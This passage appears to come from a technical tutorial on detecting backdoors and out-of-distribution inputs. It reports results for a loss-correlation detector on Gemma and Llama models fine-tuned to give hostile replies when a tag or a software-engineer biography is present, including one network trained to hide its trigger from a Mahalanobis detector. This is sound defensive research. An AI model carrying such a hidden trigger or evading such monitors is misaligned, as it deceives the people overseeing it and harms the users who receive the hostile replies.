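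Keenan and colleagues mainly tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained a network to show in response to a particular trigger. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should depend on directions in parameter space that hardly affect the loss on normal inputs. Gradients that lie in separate eigendirections of the curvature have zero covariance under the Laplace approximation, so a triggered input should correlate weakly with trusted ones.

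Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network with about 12,500 parameters. For normal inputs, 208 directions held 90% of the squared gradient length, compared with 1,605 for triggered inputs. The two groups still overlapped. The ratio they derived, which must exceed 1 for detection to work, was only 1.15. They note that real posteriors are not Gaussian, so they treat the argument as an intuition.

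The language models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to give a hostile reply when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the contextual trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis baselines combined features from eight layers and had access to the same normal data as the new method. The table shows AUROCs on inputs where the network behaved as it was trained to.

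| Trigger | Network | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple | Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Simple | Llama | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple | Llama | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | Gemma | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |
| Simple, disguised | Gemma | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

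Loss correlation did best in every comparison, by the largest margin on the contextual trigger. The last row comes from a network trained to hide the trigger from a Mahalanobis detector. People can craft inputs whose features look ordinary, and no score that depends only on those features will catch them.

These results do not carry over directly to OOD detection. For the simple and contextual triggers, one in five fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so triggered inputs were part of the network's training distribution. They were unusual only compared with the trusted set. A posterior based on all the fine-tuning data would have constrained the directions the backdoor uses. Keenan and colleagues sampled from a posterior that used only normal data, which left those directions unconstrained.

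On OOD images, the advantage mostly disappeared. This test used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's original prediction and the one at each sampled setting, instead of the loss. The divergence takes all the class probabilities into account, which matters because networks often spread their probability more evenly on OOD inputs. The table gives AUROCs on OpenOOD.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
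|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance, one input at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Correlation, all test inputs together | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Mahalanobis, unnormalised | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Highest probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |

Concordance beat the Mahalanobis score in all four columns, but it lost to the nearest-neighbour score in all four and to the highest-probability score in three. The version of concordance that uses all test inputs together had the best results on far OOD data. It places the inputs on a map by their correlations, then measures each one's distance to nearby trusted inputs. Using the test inputs together gives it an advantage over the other scores, which judge each input alone, as a detector in use often has to.

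The method is also slow. With 1,000 sampled settings, it took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the feature-based scores took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. For a small image network, it took 0.12 seconds with 2,000 settings, and about 250 settings gave nearly the same accuracy. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast feature-based detector first and using their method to check the inputs it flags. But an input with ordinary features might never reach the second detector unless the first has a very low threshold.

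The trusted set can be small but must be clean. In one image test, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of a larger trusted set contained the trigger, the AUROC of the class-wise score fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

### Patterns and their likely causes

The pattern of results across test sets often points to a cause. The table lists common patterns, with a check for each.

| Result | Likely cause | What to check |
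|---|---|---|
| Variance wins on far OOD and loses on near OOD | The variance follows the length of the features or gradients, which is ordinary for new classes | Correlation between variance and squared feature norm on ID data |
| Variance wins on near OOD and loses on far OOD | Probability variance levels off far from the decision boundary | Logit variance as inputs are scaled up |
| Mahalanobis wins on far OOD and loses on near OOD | Directions that do not distinguish the classes add noise | Relative Mahalanobis score |
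| Mahalanobis accepts black or single-coloured images | These images have small feature norms | Mahalanobis score with normalised features |
| Both scores are near 0.5 | The features overlap, the OOD set contains ID images, or the training set contained the OOD class | A linear oracle on the features, and the images themselves |
| Variance is well below 0.5 | OOD inputs have small norms, or lie in a gap where the model is certain | Feature norms, and the gap test on toy data |
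| Variance beats Mahalanobis but not the highest probability | The Mahalanobis baseline is weak, or the posterior adds little | Normalised features, and a network with known Mahalanobis results |
| Variance wins only after tuning on OOD data | Tuning leakage | Prior variance set by marginal likelihood |
| AUROC is high but FPR95 is poor | A few ID inputs have extreme scores | The highest-scoring ID inputs, by class |
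| The winner changes between seeds | The difference is small, or there are too few posterior samples | More samples, or $g^\top C g$ without sampling |
| Both scores are near 1 | The OOD set is too easy | OOD inputs closer to the training data |

Ray's results fit the pattern in which posterior-based scores beat a weak Mahalanobis baseline but only slightly improve on the highest probability. Running Mahalanobis++ on each of the five ensemble members would show how much of the ensemble's lead comes from the weakness of the baseline.

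If the AUROC is far below 0.5, an engineer could raise it by reversing the score, so that a low variance counts as unusual. This would turn 0.2 into 0.8 on that test set, but the detector would then accept any OOD inputs that have a high variance. Reversing the score is tuning on OOD data, as is any other change that an engineer makes after seeing these results. The changed detector therefore needs a test on OOD sets that were not used to find the problem.
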